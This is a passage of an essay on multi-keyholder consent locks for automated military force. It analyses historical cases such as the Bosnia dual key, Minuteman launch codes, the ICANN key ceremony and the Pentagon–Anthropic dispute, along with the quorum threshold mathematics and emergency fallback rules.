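Advance consent is also dangerous if a machine approved for air defence can be used for other purposes. A president who wanted to clear a square of protesters could call the operation a defence against drones. Hardware should therefore set the limit where possible. For instance, keyholders could give advance consent only for interceptors that cannot attack targets on the ground. Where software sets the limit, changing that software should require the full quorum.

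A requirement that humans keep control does not determine how many must agree. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. One officer supervising an air defence battery might satisfy such a requirement, and so might one officer directing armed drones in the capital, though the second case needs a quorum far more and allows far more time to assemble one.

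Two recent US cases suggest that keyholders' consent should be required before a deployment begins. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court blocked a deployment of the National Guard to Chicago in December 2025, after Illinois objected. In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to order US troops out of the war with Iran, but their resolution lacked the force of law and the war continued. The cases differ in many ways besides timing, including that the court order bound the president and the resolution did not. Still, if a quorum must consent before force is used, the check does not depend on whether a leader is willing to stop later.

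The hardest case for a slow domestic rule is an armed group storming parliament. Legislators might die while keyholders studied the evidence, and some of the keyholders might be in the building. But a plotter would also report such an attack falsely to get the machines released, and the report could be very convincing for the first half hour. A government would do better to keep enough human police and soldiers to respond during that time, and to make the automated force wait for the full quorum.

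## How locks were loosened after they blocked or seemed likely to

When a lock blocks a legitimate use of force, its owners have a reason to weaken it. In Bosnia in the 1990s, NATO aircraft could attack only if both NATO and the United Nations agreed. In July 1995 the UN's consent came too late to save a town it had promised to protect, and within weeks governments changed who could give that consent.

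### Two keys over Bosnia

In the Bosnian war, a mainly Muslim government fought Bosnian Serb forces that had most of the heavy weapons. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared six besieged places "safe areas". According to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the commander of the UN peacekeepers estimated that it would take about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Council settled for about 7,600 and the threat of NATO air power.

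NATO and the UN then had to decide who could order an attack. Some NATO members wanted to choose the times and places. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, objected because the UN was responsible for the safety of its people on the ground. Under a compromise in August 1993, Boutros-Ghali had to authorize the first use of air power, and each air strike needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander. Officials called this the "dual key", a 2-of-2 quorum in which either side could block a strike. Jenonne Walker, a White House official at the time, recalled that the rule "snuck in" over American objections, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), a record of a conference of people who took part in the decisions.

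Getting the UN's consent took several steps. A few hundred Dutch peacekeepers were stationed in Srebrenica, one of the safe areas. Their requests for close air support, meaning air attacks on forces that were attacking them, went to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to one in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb. There, General Bernard Janvier, the force commander, and Yasushi Akashi, the senior UN civilian in the region, could approve them. If the two headquarters and the two officials had each let through 90% of the valid requests that reached them, only 66% of valid requests would have succeeded, even if NATO had always been willing.

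The Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica on July 6, 1995. The UN's investigators later reconstructed what happened to the requests:

| July 1995 | Request for close air support | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | The Dutch commander asks after a tank fires on an observation post | Tuzla approves, but Sarajevo discourages it |
| 8th | The Dutch commander asks again about the same post | Sarajevo discourages it and prefers to withdraw the soldiers |
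| 9th | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with targets | Zagreb keeps it ready in case of a further attack |
| 10th, evening | The Dutch commander asks as Serb infantry advance | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, but Janvier puts it off until morning |
| 11th, from 7:45 a.m. | The Dutch battalion asks at least once more | Akashi approves at 12:17 p.m. |

The officials with the UN key do not seem to have known about the first two requests. Janvier had told his subordinates to use air power only as a last resort. General Kees Nicolai, the chief of staff in Sarajevo, thought the situation did not yet meet this condition, and staff officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with him. On July 9 an aide could truthfully tell Akashi that Zagreb had received no request. A subordinate can stop a request before any keyholder sees it, so a designer who counts only keyholders would miss this kind of blocking.

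To meet Janvier's condition, Nicolai had the Dutch set up positions on the roads into town, where the Serbs would have to attack peacekeepers to advance. The UN then warned the Serbs in writing that an attack on these positions would bring air support. The Serbs tried to go around the positions. The UN's investigators thought the warning might have led the Serbs to think they could attack the town's Muslim defenders with impunity.

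On the evening of July 10, Janvier decided an attack in the dark risked hitting his own side. The Dutch commander, Thom Karremans, also thought air support would not be useful that night, but wanted it ready by six. Early the next morning the Dutch took shelter because they believed large air strikes would begin automatically, but their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack. The aircraft had been in the air since six and went back to Italy to refuel. A Serb flag was flying in the town by 2:07 p.m., and two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs at about 2:40. The Serbs then threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, the Dutch defence minister asked for the attacks to stop, and Akashi agreed.

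Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys over the following days. Earlier air attacks might have prevented this. Captured documents suggest that Serb commanders first planned only to shrink the safe area, and decided on July 9 to take the town after meeting little resistance. If so, the requests that Nicolai turned down on July 6 and 8 may have mattered most. But Karremans warned on July 9 that the Serbs would answer air attacks with artillery, which NATO probably couldn't destroy all at once.

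### Using hostages to block a strike

The Serbs had found that they could stop NATO's aircraft by threatening the UN. In April 1994, when a UN general called in air support at Goražde, another safe area, the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel. On May 25 and 26, 1995, NATO bombed ammunition bunkers near the Bosnian Serb headquarters. By the afternoon of the 26th, the Serbs had taken hostage or trapped more than 400 UN personnel, some of whom they handcuffed to likely targets.

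An enemy can block any 2-of-2 quorum by making one of the two keyholders unwilling to agree. The Serbs could do little to frighten NATO's southern commander, but the UN was more exposed because it had people all over Serb-held territory.

General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, had telephoned the governments that supplied his troops beforehand to find out whether they would accept the risk that the Serbs might take hostages. They told him to go ahead and bomb. After two rounds of bombing, he said, they were no longer willing. A designer estimating p should therefore be skeptical of promises that keyholders make before anyone has threatened them.

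Within days Smith's superiors told him that the safety of UN personnel came before the mission. Janvier met Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, on June 4. According to a record of the meeting summarized by the National Security Archive (2015), Mladić tied the release of the remaining hostages to a guarantee against further air strikes. A Bosnian minister later alleged that Janvier had agreed. The UN's investigators found no evidence of a deal, and neither man's notes record a promise. But Mladić may not have needed a promise, since the threat of more hostage-taking already made the UN reluctant to bomb.

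The governments behind NATO's key were hesitating too. In late May, President Bill Clinton's advisers agreed to an unannounced pause in the bombing, after Clinton spoke with the leaders of France and Britain. Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister, said nobody had told his government. The Dutch, who had soldiers in Srebrenica, did not know that members of the quorum they were relying on had become less likely to consent.

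### Changing who held the UN's key

On July 21, ten days after Srebrenica fell, ministers from 15 countries met in London. Britain's foreign secretary announced afterwards that an attack on Goražde would bring a substantial and decisive response. NATO then approved air strikes to defend Goražde for as long as NATO and UN commanders judged them necessary, and on August 1 it extended the plan to three other safe areas.

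NATO and the UN each kept a key. Boutros-Ghali moved the UN's key from the civilians to Janvier, overruling Akashi, who worried that air strikes would become practically automatic. UN commanders also worked to get their people out of places where the Serbs could seize them. France, Britain and the Netherlands provided a heavily armed reaction force.

On August 28 a mortar shell killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so Smith temporarily held the UN's key. His investigators concluded that Serb forces had fired the shell. Some of his troops were still crossing Serb-held territory on their way out of Goražde, so he hid this conclusion from Mladić until they were safe. He gave the UN's consent at about eight that evening, nine hours after the attack, though the Holocaust Museum's account dates the consent to the 29th. The bombing began early on August 30.

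The faster decision came with less oversight. Smith consulted neither his UN superiors nor the governments whose soldiers might suffer retaliation. Officials in New York learned of his decision six hours later, before they had confirmation of who had fired the shell. By September 6, aircraft were attacking targets in the far north of the country. The New York officials worried that the campaign had reached a stage that neither NATO nor the Security Council had authorized.

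It was also unclear how easily the UN could stop the strikes it had started. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were in no position to halt them. This may have been partly a bargaining position, since Janvier offered the same day to recommend a halt if the Serbs met his terms, and NATO did pause for several days. Consent that expires unless renewed would reduce this problem.

The gains were large. Smith opened a road into Sarajevo on September 3, and no one fired on the traffic. The war ended that autumn, though the bombing was only one cause. Croatian and Bosnian government troops had also been taking territory, and the United States was leading a new round of negotiations.

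### Whether to blame the rule or the keyholders

People who took part in these decisions still disagree about why air power came so late. Participants in the 2015 conference agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that David Harland, a UN official who helped write the 1999 investigation, also blamed the UN force's command structure.

The best evidence against blaming the two-key rule is that NATO and the UN kept it. Strikes in August 1995 needed two consents, as they had in July. The Security Council's resolution on air power did not change either. In May 1995 Boutros-Ghali read it as allowing force only in self-defence, but in September his officials cited it to justify a bombing campaign. Harland thought the Council's resolutions contained "plenty of language" to allow force if governments had wanted to use it.

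Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping in 1995 and was secretary-general when the investigation came out, explained why he and his colleagues had been so reluctant to use air power. They thought that air strikes would make the UN a party to the war, that they might be unable to stop the strikes once they began, and that bombing would disrupt aid deliveries. They also feared reprisals against the peacekeepers. Annan concluded that they had been wrong to say repeatedly in public that they would use air power only as a last resort.

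*Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam, 2003) puts more of the blame on governments. Leaders in the UN, NATO and individual countries gave conflicting instructions, and commanders in the field had to decide how much danger to accept for an unclear purpose. On this account, a commander with a key could not know which decision the governments wanted.

A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the keyholders' willingness to agree. Suppose that in July NATO would have consented to a justified strike 90% of the time and the UN only 10% of the time, and that they decided independently. Both would have agreed to 9% of justified strikes. Letting either act alone would have raised the share approved to 91%, while keeping both keys but making the UN as willing as NATO would have raised it to 81%. The second change gets most of the benefit and still prevents NATO from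 endangering peacekeepers without the UN's agreement.

The governments made something close to the second change, and most of the improvement probably came from giving the UN's key to someone with clearer instructions and fewer exposed troops. But under the two-key rule, the UN's reluctance alone was enough to block a strike. If a third body had held a key and any two could have authorized a strike, hostage-taking would have had to sway two of them to prevent one.

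### Minuteman's eight zeros

For years, the coded lock on the Minuteman missile apparently did nothing to stop the missile's own crews. A crew had to unlock a missile from a panel with eight dials before it would accept a launch command. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, quotes a manual in effect in June 1973 that required crews to keep the dials at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist has a step for turning the switch beside the dials, but none for entering a code. Blair says the dials stayed at zero during a launch too, and that crews checked this before turning the switch.

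The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. According to Blair, it supported this claim with a picture of a panel that came into use only in 1977, and did not mention that the equipment had changed.

Blair has the better evidence. According to an official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the 1977 change removed the enabling code from the launch centres and ended their "independent launch capability". So before then, the crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the digits were.

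The manuals give no reason for choosing zeros. Blair wrote in a 2004 essay that Strategic Air Command worried more about a code delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. If he was right, the command weakened the lock because it feared the lock would block a launch, before it had ever done so. An inspector who checked only whether the missiles had a coded lock would have missed the weakness.

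The lock became stronger because Strategic Air Command needed something to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant that each crew would be on duty more often. To make this bearable, it decided to let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep during a shift. Many officers had already been doing so, against the rule.

The program, called Rivet Save, replaced the panels. The new ones unlocked a missile only after the crew entered a code that came with the launch order. A manual from March 1978 includes a step for entering the code. Blair calls this requirement the first technical obstacle to launching the missiles without proper authorization.

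The trade was probably a good one. In the earlier example, a plotter had about a 0.1% chance of capturing complete crews at two of a squadron's five centres. If the officer who stayed awake could also do the sleeping officer's part, the plotter would need only one officer at each of two centres, and the chance would rise to 8%. With the new code, even a plotter who controlled every officer in the squadron would still need something from outside it.

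The code did add a way to block a launch, because a garbled code would leave a missile locked. But the code arrived in the same message as the order, so a crew that received no message had neither the code nor a valid order. Sending the code separately would have added a second delivery that could fail.

### Lost keys and a stuck safe

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of people who study codes, could not count the ballots in its election because one trustee had permanently lost a key. The voting software encrypted the ballots, and all three trustees had to take part to count them. This 3-of-3 quorum kept any two trustees from secretly reading people's votes. The association ran the election again with a 2-of-3 quorum and promised the trustees written instructions for looking after their keys.

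The association should have expected a failure like this eventually. If each trustee has a 99% chance of producing a working key, a 3-of-3 quorum fails in 3% of elections. Over fifteen annual elections, the chance of at least one failure is 36%. A 2-of-3 quorum fails in only 0.03% of elections.

Two dishonest trustees can now read the votes. If each has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that enough of them are dishonest to do this rises from one in a million to 0.03%. A leak may well be a worse error than a failed election, because an election can be held again but a leaked ballot can't be made secret again. Even so, with these probabilities, unanimity is better under Sah's formula only when the loss ratio (β) is above 99. The new threshold is therefore sensible for most plausible values of β, and it would have been sensible before the trustee lost the key.

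Three of seven outside officers must take part to activate the internet's master key. In February 2020, a safe at ICANN's California site would not open, and a locksmith had to drill it. The ceremony to activate the key took place four days late. ICANN repaired the equipment and kept the three-officer rule, which was the right response because the officers had not caused the delay.

In April the pandemic made it hard for officers to travel. Several sent ICANN the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and its staff used them while the officers watched by video. The staff also prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so they would not have to meet again soon.

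The threshold was still formally three of seven, but one organization's employees had enough keys to meet it without an officer in the room. Video and tamper-evident packaging made secret misuse harder, but a remote officer could only object to what the staff did and could no longer stop them by refusing to use a key. This workaround would be much more dangerous for armed force, because a general who collected five ministers' keys "for safekeeping" during an epidemic could use the force before any of the ministers could object.

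### Removing a supplier's veto

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to remove the company's veto over two uses of Claude before it could block anything. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, so either use required the company's agreement as well as the government's decision. This resembled a 2-of-2 quorum, except that it rested only on a contractual promise.

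Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such language, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

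Hegseth's argument covered the risk of a blocked defence, but only in general terms. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, an approving commentary on a conservative legal blog, says his central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. Those operations would include responding to an invasion, but also many that leave weeks to negotiate. The argument therefore applies to any supplier veto and is only weak evidence that a sudden attack was the main concern.

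On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. It is much easier to establish such a risk than to show that Anthropic's limits would have blocked a necessary defence. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

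There is a good case against letting a supplier block a country's defence. Voters didn't choose the company, and an enemy could threaten its staff or buy its shares. If the government and the supplier are each independently 90% likely to consent to a valid order in an emergency, requiring consent from both would block 19% of valid orders, compared with 10% if only the government had to consent.

The Pentagon was right that a single company should not have a veto, but that is a poor reason to exclude every outside keyholder. Removing the supplier leaves the decision to government officials who answer to one president. A legislature could instead give the second key to a court or a committee of its own members. It could even give the supplier one of nine keys and require five to agree. If the supplier always refused and the other eight keyholders were each 90% reliable, this rule would still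 block only 0.5% of valid orders.

### Whether failures push designers toward weaker locks

These cases partly support the claim that failures weaken locks:

| Case | Reason for the change | How many had to agree | Effect on protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1995 | Blocking | Two, before and after | Weaker, since a general could consent without asking civilians |
| Minuteman, 1977 | Saving money on crews | Two crews, before and after | Probably stronger, since the new code outweighed the sleeping officer |
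| Cryptologists' election, 2025 | Blocking | Three, then two | Weaker |
| Internet master key, April 2020 | Fear of blocking | Three, before and after | Weaker, since staff held the officers' keys |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Fear of blocking | Two, then one, for two uses | Weaker |

Owners who had suffered or feared blocking usually loosened their locks, as Eisenhower did when he gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. ICANN did not loosen its lock after a safe got stuck, because it could fix the cause directly. Owners tighten their locks after capture. When thieves took money from the Ronin bridge, its owners raised the threshold from five to eight. Owners therefore seem to correct for whichever error they have just seen or most fear.

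This sample is small and leaves out locks that blocked something without anyone hearing about it or changing the rules, so it can't show how often owners overreact.

Even so, there is reason to expect weapons locks to weaken over time, because owners see blocking far more often than capture, even when the lock is equally good at preventing both. Take a 5-of-9 quorum that blocks 0.089% of legitimate uses and allows 0.089% of attempted seizures. If the keyholders practise every week and somebody tries to seize the force once in 50 years, the lock will fail to open in a drill about once every 22 years, and a plotter will succeed about once every 56,000 years. Owners who adjust the lock after each failure would have about 2,600 reasons to loosen it for every reason to tighten it.

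A successful seizure may not lead to a correction either. Ronin's owners could raise their bridge's threshold after the theft because they still controlled it, but people who have seized an army also control its lock and are unlikely to make the army harder for themselves to use. A government therefore has to protect against a seizure beforehand and can't rely on learning from one.

The cryptologists were probably right to lower their threshold, because one careless person could defeat the whole election. But in Bosnia the first two requests never reached the keyholders, and in February 2020 the problem was a safe. A lower threshold would not have fixed either problem. Before changing the threshold, a reviewer should find out where the missing consent was held up, and whether a substitute, a better communication link or a clearer instruction would have been enough.

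The reviewer should also ask who is proposing the change. Strategic Air Command set the rules for its own crews, and the Pentagon sought to remove a limit on itself. People who operate a lock notice the delays it causes, but the people a captured force would harm may not know that someone has weakened it. A permanent reduction in the threshold should therefore need the consent of someone outside the organization that finds the lock inconvenient.

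## Rules that change the threshold in an emergency

The owners in these cases mostly made their locks easier to open in response to a failure or the fear of one. They could instead have written a fallback rule in advance, which lowers or bypasses the normal threshold under stated conditions. Predelegation is one such rule. Others remove missing keyholders from the count, lower the threshold as time passes, or set different thresholds for different acts. Each rule gives a plotter another way to open the lock. If any two of nine keyholders can release the force after declaring an emergency, a plotter who can fake an emergency needs only two keyholders, however high the normal threshold is.

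### Removing a keyholder who does not answer

Zhang and colleagues began with three business partners who owned a large amount of bitcoin. The partners wanted to require all three to agree before anyone could spend it, but feared that one lost key would freeze it forever. A split key alone cannot solve both problems. If two partners could reach the money whenever the third was missing, they could pretend that the third was missing, so the lock would effectively be 2-of-3 from the start.

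The solution is to make the two partners prove that the third is absent. They send an accusation to a tamper-resistant chip, which prepares two transactions. The first puts a tiny sum on the blockchain, the public record of payments. The second moves the whole fund to a new lock that needs only the two accusers' keys, but it works only if the tiny sum is still unspent after about 24 hours. An accused partner who still has a key can cancel the accusation by spending the tiny sum in that time. Zhang and colleagues tried both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. A falsely accused user replied in time and kept her access, and the system removed a user who had disappeared.

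They describe this as 3-of-3 becoming 2-of-3, although the two must be the remaining partners. If one of them also disappears, the last partner can get the money alone.

Zhang and colleagues require that a lowered threshold still need the consent of every living keyholder, so a majority of four keyholders cannot become a majority of three in the same way. A majority of four is three people. Once the fourth keyholder has died, all three survivors must agree, and each can stop an order. Changing the rule to a majority of three would require only two people to agree, which would let two survivors overrule the third. The threshold therefore has to stay at three.

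Suppose a 5-of-9 lock on a drone fleet instead allowed a majority of the survivors to act. A plotter with four keyholders could make two of the others disappear, and the plotter's four would then be a majority of the remaining seven. Under the stricter rule, the threshold stays at five until fewer than five keyholders remain, and then all the survivors must agree. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1 for each survivor, the results are:

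| Keyholders left | Consents needed | Chance of blocking | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

An ordinary 5-of-9 lock would block every order once four or fewer keyholders were left. The emergency rule therefore helps a great deal after a devastating strike, but it does nothing about smaller losses.

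The chip is a new target because, in the basic design, its key can spend the whole fund. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safer version for three partners who only want to survive the loss of one key. The partners use a 3-of-4 quorum in which the chip holds the fourth key and releases it only after a proof of absence. Someone who breaks into the chip still needs two partners' keys.

A keyholder who replies but refuses consent does not count as absent. Zhang and colleagues do penalize refusal in a version for a company that holds customers' money, treating the company as absent if it rejects a customer's correct password. A chip can check the password, but it cannot check whether a keyholder was wrong to refuse to send armed drones into a city, so for armed force any reply has to count as presence. Five captured keyholders could therefore keep a 5-of-9 lock shut by answering every challenge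 and refusing consent.

### When silence does not mean death

If proof that keyholders are absent lowers the threshold, someone can lower it by kidnapping keyholders or jamming their communications. A plotter with the support of two of nine keyholders would normally need three more to consent. Under this rule, keeping the other seven silent for a day would be enough. The KGB cut off Gorbachev's communications for longer than that in 1991.

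Zhang and colleagues assume that the accused can always reach a channel that nobody can block. A public blockchain comes close to being such a channel for money, because a user needs to reach only some of its many computers, but a minister under house arrest may not be able to reach any of them.

A rule that lowers the threshold when some keyholders stop responding could lead to conflicting orders. If a broken cable separates five of the nine keyholders from the other four, the five can still give an order as usual. The four hear nothing from the five, so after a waiting period the lower threshold lets them give the opposite order. To prevent this, the drones must accept only orders that appear on a single shared record, but an enemy who disables that record can then block all orders.

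A 24-hour wait is useless against most sudden attacks, but a much shorter one would remove keyholders who are merely slow to answer. With the five-minute average delay used earlier, a keyholder who is alive and willing takes longer than five minutes to answer 37% of the time, so a five-minute rule would remove about three of nine such keyholders on average. A 30-minute rule would wrongly remove only 0.25% of them, or 14% if jamming tripled the average delay. The 30-minute rule might therefore work during a ground invasion, but faster attacks would require substitutes.

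*Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains* (Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues) recommends a waiting period of months or even years for claims to lost digital money, because the owner may be away for a long time and a powerful attacker may block the owner's reply until the period ends. The claimant must also pay a fee, which the owner keeps if the claim is false, but a fee would not deter someone trying to take over a country.

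The US House of Representatives can lower its quorum in an emergency. According to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, it must first call its members for more than 72 hours in total without reaching a quorum. An official then reports to the leaders of both parties which members are incapacitated, unable to attend or unaccounted for. After more than 24 further hours of calls, the House bases its quorum on the members who answered. If 100 of the 435 members had answered, 51 would be a quorum and 26 of those could pass a bill.

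This rule fails Zhang and colleagues' test because some survivors can act without the others. That is more acceptable in a legislature, which can repeal a law when its members return, than in a force that can bomb a city. A weapons lock should copy two features of the House rule. The quorum rises again as missing members appear, and members meeting under the lowered quorum cannot use it to vacate the seat of a colleague who is well but unable to attend. Without a similar limit, keyholders acting under a lowered threshold could dismiss the missing ones and make the lower threshold permanent.

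Restoring the threshold requires switching the drones to a new key as well as readmitting the missing keyholder. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with ordinary secret sharing, people who already have enough pieces to rebuild the old key can always do so.

A government should also settle the rule's legality before it needs the rule. When the House adopted its version in 2005, a member objected that it was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* reports that the House disposed of the objection by voting to proceed. If people first raised such an objection during an invasion, officers might not know whose orders were valid.

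### Thresholds that change with time

A threshold can also change on a schedule, whether or not anyone is missing. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of a company whose chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold its bitcoin under a 2-of-3 quorum. After a year, any one of the three can spend the money, and after five years the chairman can spend it alone. This keeps the money recoverable if the executives lose their keys or die in a plane crash.

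To find the best threshold, they start with a lock that does not change. Let V be the value of the money, u the chance that the owner can collect enough signatures, and w the chance that a thief can. The expected loss is

V(1−u) + ½Vuw

The first term is the loss when the owner is locked out. The second covers the case in which both can open the lock, where they assume that each has an even chance of getting the money. They write τ for the threshold as a share of the keys, k/n, and assume that both chances fall as it rises:

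u = 1 − aτ²/2 and w = 1 − bτ²/2

A larger a or b means that the chance falls faster. The threshold with the smallest expected loss is

τ* = √((b−a)/ab)

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 2.5, τ* is about 0.77, or seven keys out of nine. At that threshold, the owner can open the lock 70% of the time and the thief 25% of the time.

Since (b−a)/ab equals 1/a − 1/b, the best threshold rises when a falls or b rises. Stamping keys on a fireproof plate makes them easier for the owner to keep, which lowers a. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9 raises τ* from 0.77 to 0.84, because the owner can meet a high threshold more often. Putting the keys in a safe raises b. Raising b from 2 to 2.5 raises τ* from 0.71 to 0.77, because each extra signature then reduces the thief's chance by more.

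Better security lowers the best threshold under Sah's formula but raises it in Ray and Saraswathi's model. With nine keyholders, reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered Sah's best threshold from five to four. The results differ because of the curves Ray and Saraswathi chose, in which better security makes the thief's chance fall faster at every threshold. If keyholders are independent, better security makes even low thresholds fairly safe, so requiring a few more consents adds little protection. Independent keyholders are a better description of a weapons lock. In both models, better access raises the best threshold. Under Sah's formula, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from five to six.

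Their loss function is also a poor fit for armed force because it treats theft and lockout as equally bad. The owner loses V either way, and a thief who takes money the owner can't reach does no further harm. But a locked drone fleet only fails to defend the country, while a captured one can attack it. Suppose the loss is instead (1−u) + βw, where 1 is the harm from one blocked defence. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold jumps from zero to 0.89 as β passes 0.4, and no value in between is best for any β. These curves are too crude for choosing k for a weapons lock.

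Ray and Saraswathi then let the two chances change over time. If the thief's chance of opening the lock shrinks, the threshold should fall. In the example with τ* = 0.77, cutting the thief's chance by a fifth at every threshold lowers τ* to 0.63. The thief's chance may instead grow as the owner keeps using and exposing the keys. If it grows by a fifth, τ* rises to 0.86.

They conclude that the threshold should rise later only if the thief's chance grows faster than the owner's falls. This condition seems too strict. In their formula, the owner's decline multiplies everything that depends on the threshold by the same factor, so it cannot affect which threshold is best, and the best threshold rises whenever the thief's chance grows. This is also why they find that the owner's gradual loss of keys never justifies a change by itself. But among real keyholders, losses hurt high thresholds most.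 In the earlier example, the best threshold dropped from five to three when p fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

A weapons lock could lower its threshold over time, starting at 7-of-9 and falling to 5-of-9 ten minutes after a request. A plotter with five keyholders would wait ten minutes, so the chance of capture would be 0.089%, the same as under an ordinary 5-of-9 lock, instead of the 0.0003% under a fixed 7-of-9 lock. The delay adds protection only if the loyal keyholders can act during it. If the lock announced every request to all nine, and any three objections stopped the threshold from falling, the chance of capture would drop to about 0.006%. But three keyholders working for a foreign enemy could then object during an invasion, which would keep the threshold at seven and leave only six other keyholders to meet it.

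### Thresholds for different acts

Letting a few keyholders approve interceptors that can hit only missiles in flight does much less harm than letting them send armed drones into the capital. With nine keyholders, p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the threshold is three for interceptors, where the loss ratio (β) is 0.001, and seven for domestic deployment, where it is 10,000.

This works only if a plotter cannot pass off a domestic deployment as an interception. Suppose the lock accepts a false label 1% of the time. A plotter has at least three captured keyholders in 5.3% of attempts, and would then have a 1% chance of getting drones over the capital. The overall chance of capture would be about 0.053%, almost 180 times what it would be if seven consents were always required. Raising the domestic threshold to nine would hardly help.

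In American law, the limits on using force can depend on what an action is called. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", a word it does not define, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the action. In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that the government said were carrying drugs. The White House reported the first strike two days later, which started the 60-day period.

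As the deadline approached, the government decided that the strikes were not hostilities. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* said the law had been understood to apply when US service members were placed "in harm's way". Drones had carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to shoot back.

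Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues convincingly that this reading is wrong. The law's drafters chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict", and presidents of both parties had reported missile strikes that put few Americans at risk. But the Obama administration had relied on a similar reading for Libya in 2011. A limit that applies only when a country's own soldiers are in danger might never apply to an automated force.

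The person requesting force should therefore not choose which category the request falls under. The lock could classify requests by facts that a machine can check, such as where the drones will fly and what they carry, instead of by their stated purpose. A category defined as "any armed flight over national territory" is harder to evade than one defined as "domestic policing". An attacker could still feed the drones a false position, so the checks should not all depend on one navigation system. Changing the categories should require the highest threshold, or a plotter could first move an act into a category that needs fewer keyholders.

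Doubtful cases should go to the higher threshold. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends a similar rule for AI systems, under which ambiguous or high-consequence cases automatically go to higher levels of review. However, an enemy could create doubt on purpose. Invaders who enter the capital in police uniforms could make a real defence look like an attack on the country's own police. The defenders would then need seven consents instead of five, and their chance of being blocked would rise from 0.089% to 5.3% unless they had time to wait for more keyholders.

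A plotter could also split one large operation into many small ones that each need only a few keyholders to agree. A daily limit on the total force released would help, like the daily spending limits that Zhang and colleagues propose for shared money.

### Starting and stopping

Most people would want it to be easier to stop an automated force than to start it. If both require five of nine keyholders to agree, a plotter who controls five can start the force, and the other four cannot stop it even if they all object.

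A lower threshold for stopping solves this problem but makes it easier for an enemy to disarm the country. The table uses c = 0.1 for an enemy trying to capture keyholders and p = 0.9 for each loyal keyholder's chance of acting in time.

| Keyholders needed to halt | Chance an enemy can halt a real defence | Chance four loyal keyholders can halt a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 94.8% |
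| 4 | 0.83% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 0.089% | 0% |

A three-person halt would usually stop a seizure, but one enemy attempt in 19 would capture enough keyholders to disarm the defender.

Limiting the scope and length of a halt can reduce this risk. Three keyholders might be able to ground armed drones over the country's own cities for an hour, but not interceptors or forces at the border. Requiring six consents to end the halt early, rather than five, would prevent a plotter with five keyholders from immediately restarting the drones. During a real defence, six loyal keyholders could overrule three saboteurs, but only if all six responded, which would happen 53% of the time.

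The War Powers Resolution originally let simple majorities in both houses of Congress order forces out of hostilities without the president's signature. After a Supreme Court decision in 1983, most lawyers came to regard that power as unconstitutional. Congress now uses a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. As a result, ending a war that a president started alone takes hundreds of legislators if the president objects.

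The June 2026 resolution on the Iran war did not bind the president because it was of the older kind. The Senate passed it by 50 votes to 48 (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). Three months later, the Senate was preparing to vote again on halting the war (PBS News, *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action*, 2026). If keyholders are to be able to stop an automated force, the lock itself should carry out their decision, so that they do not need the cooperation of the person they are trying to stop.

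### Consent that expires

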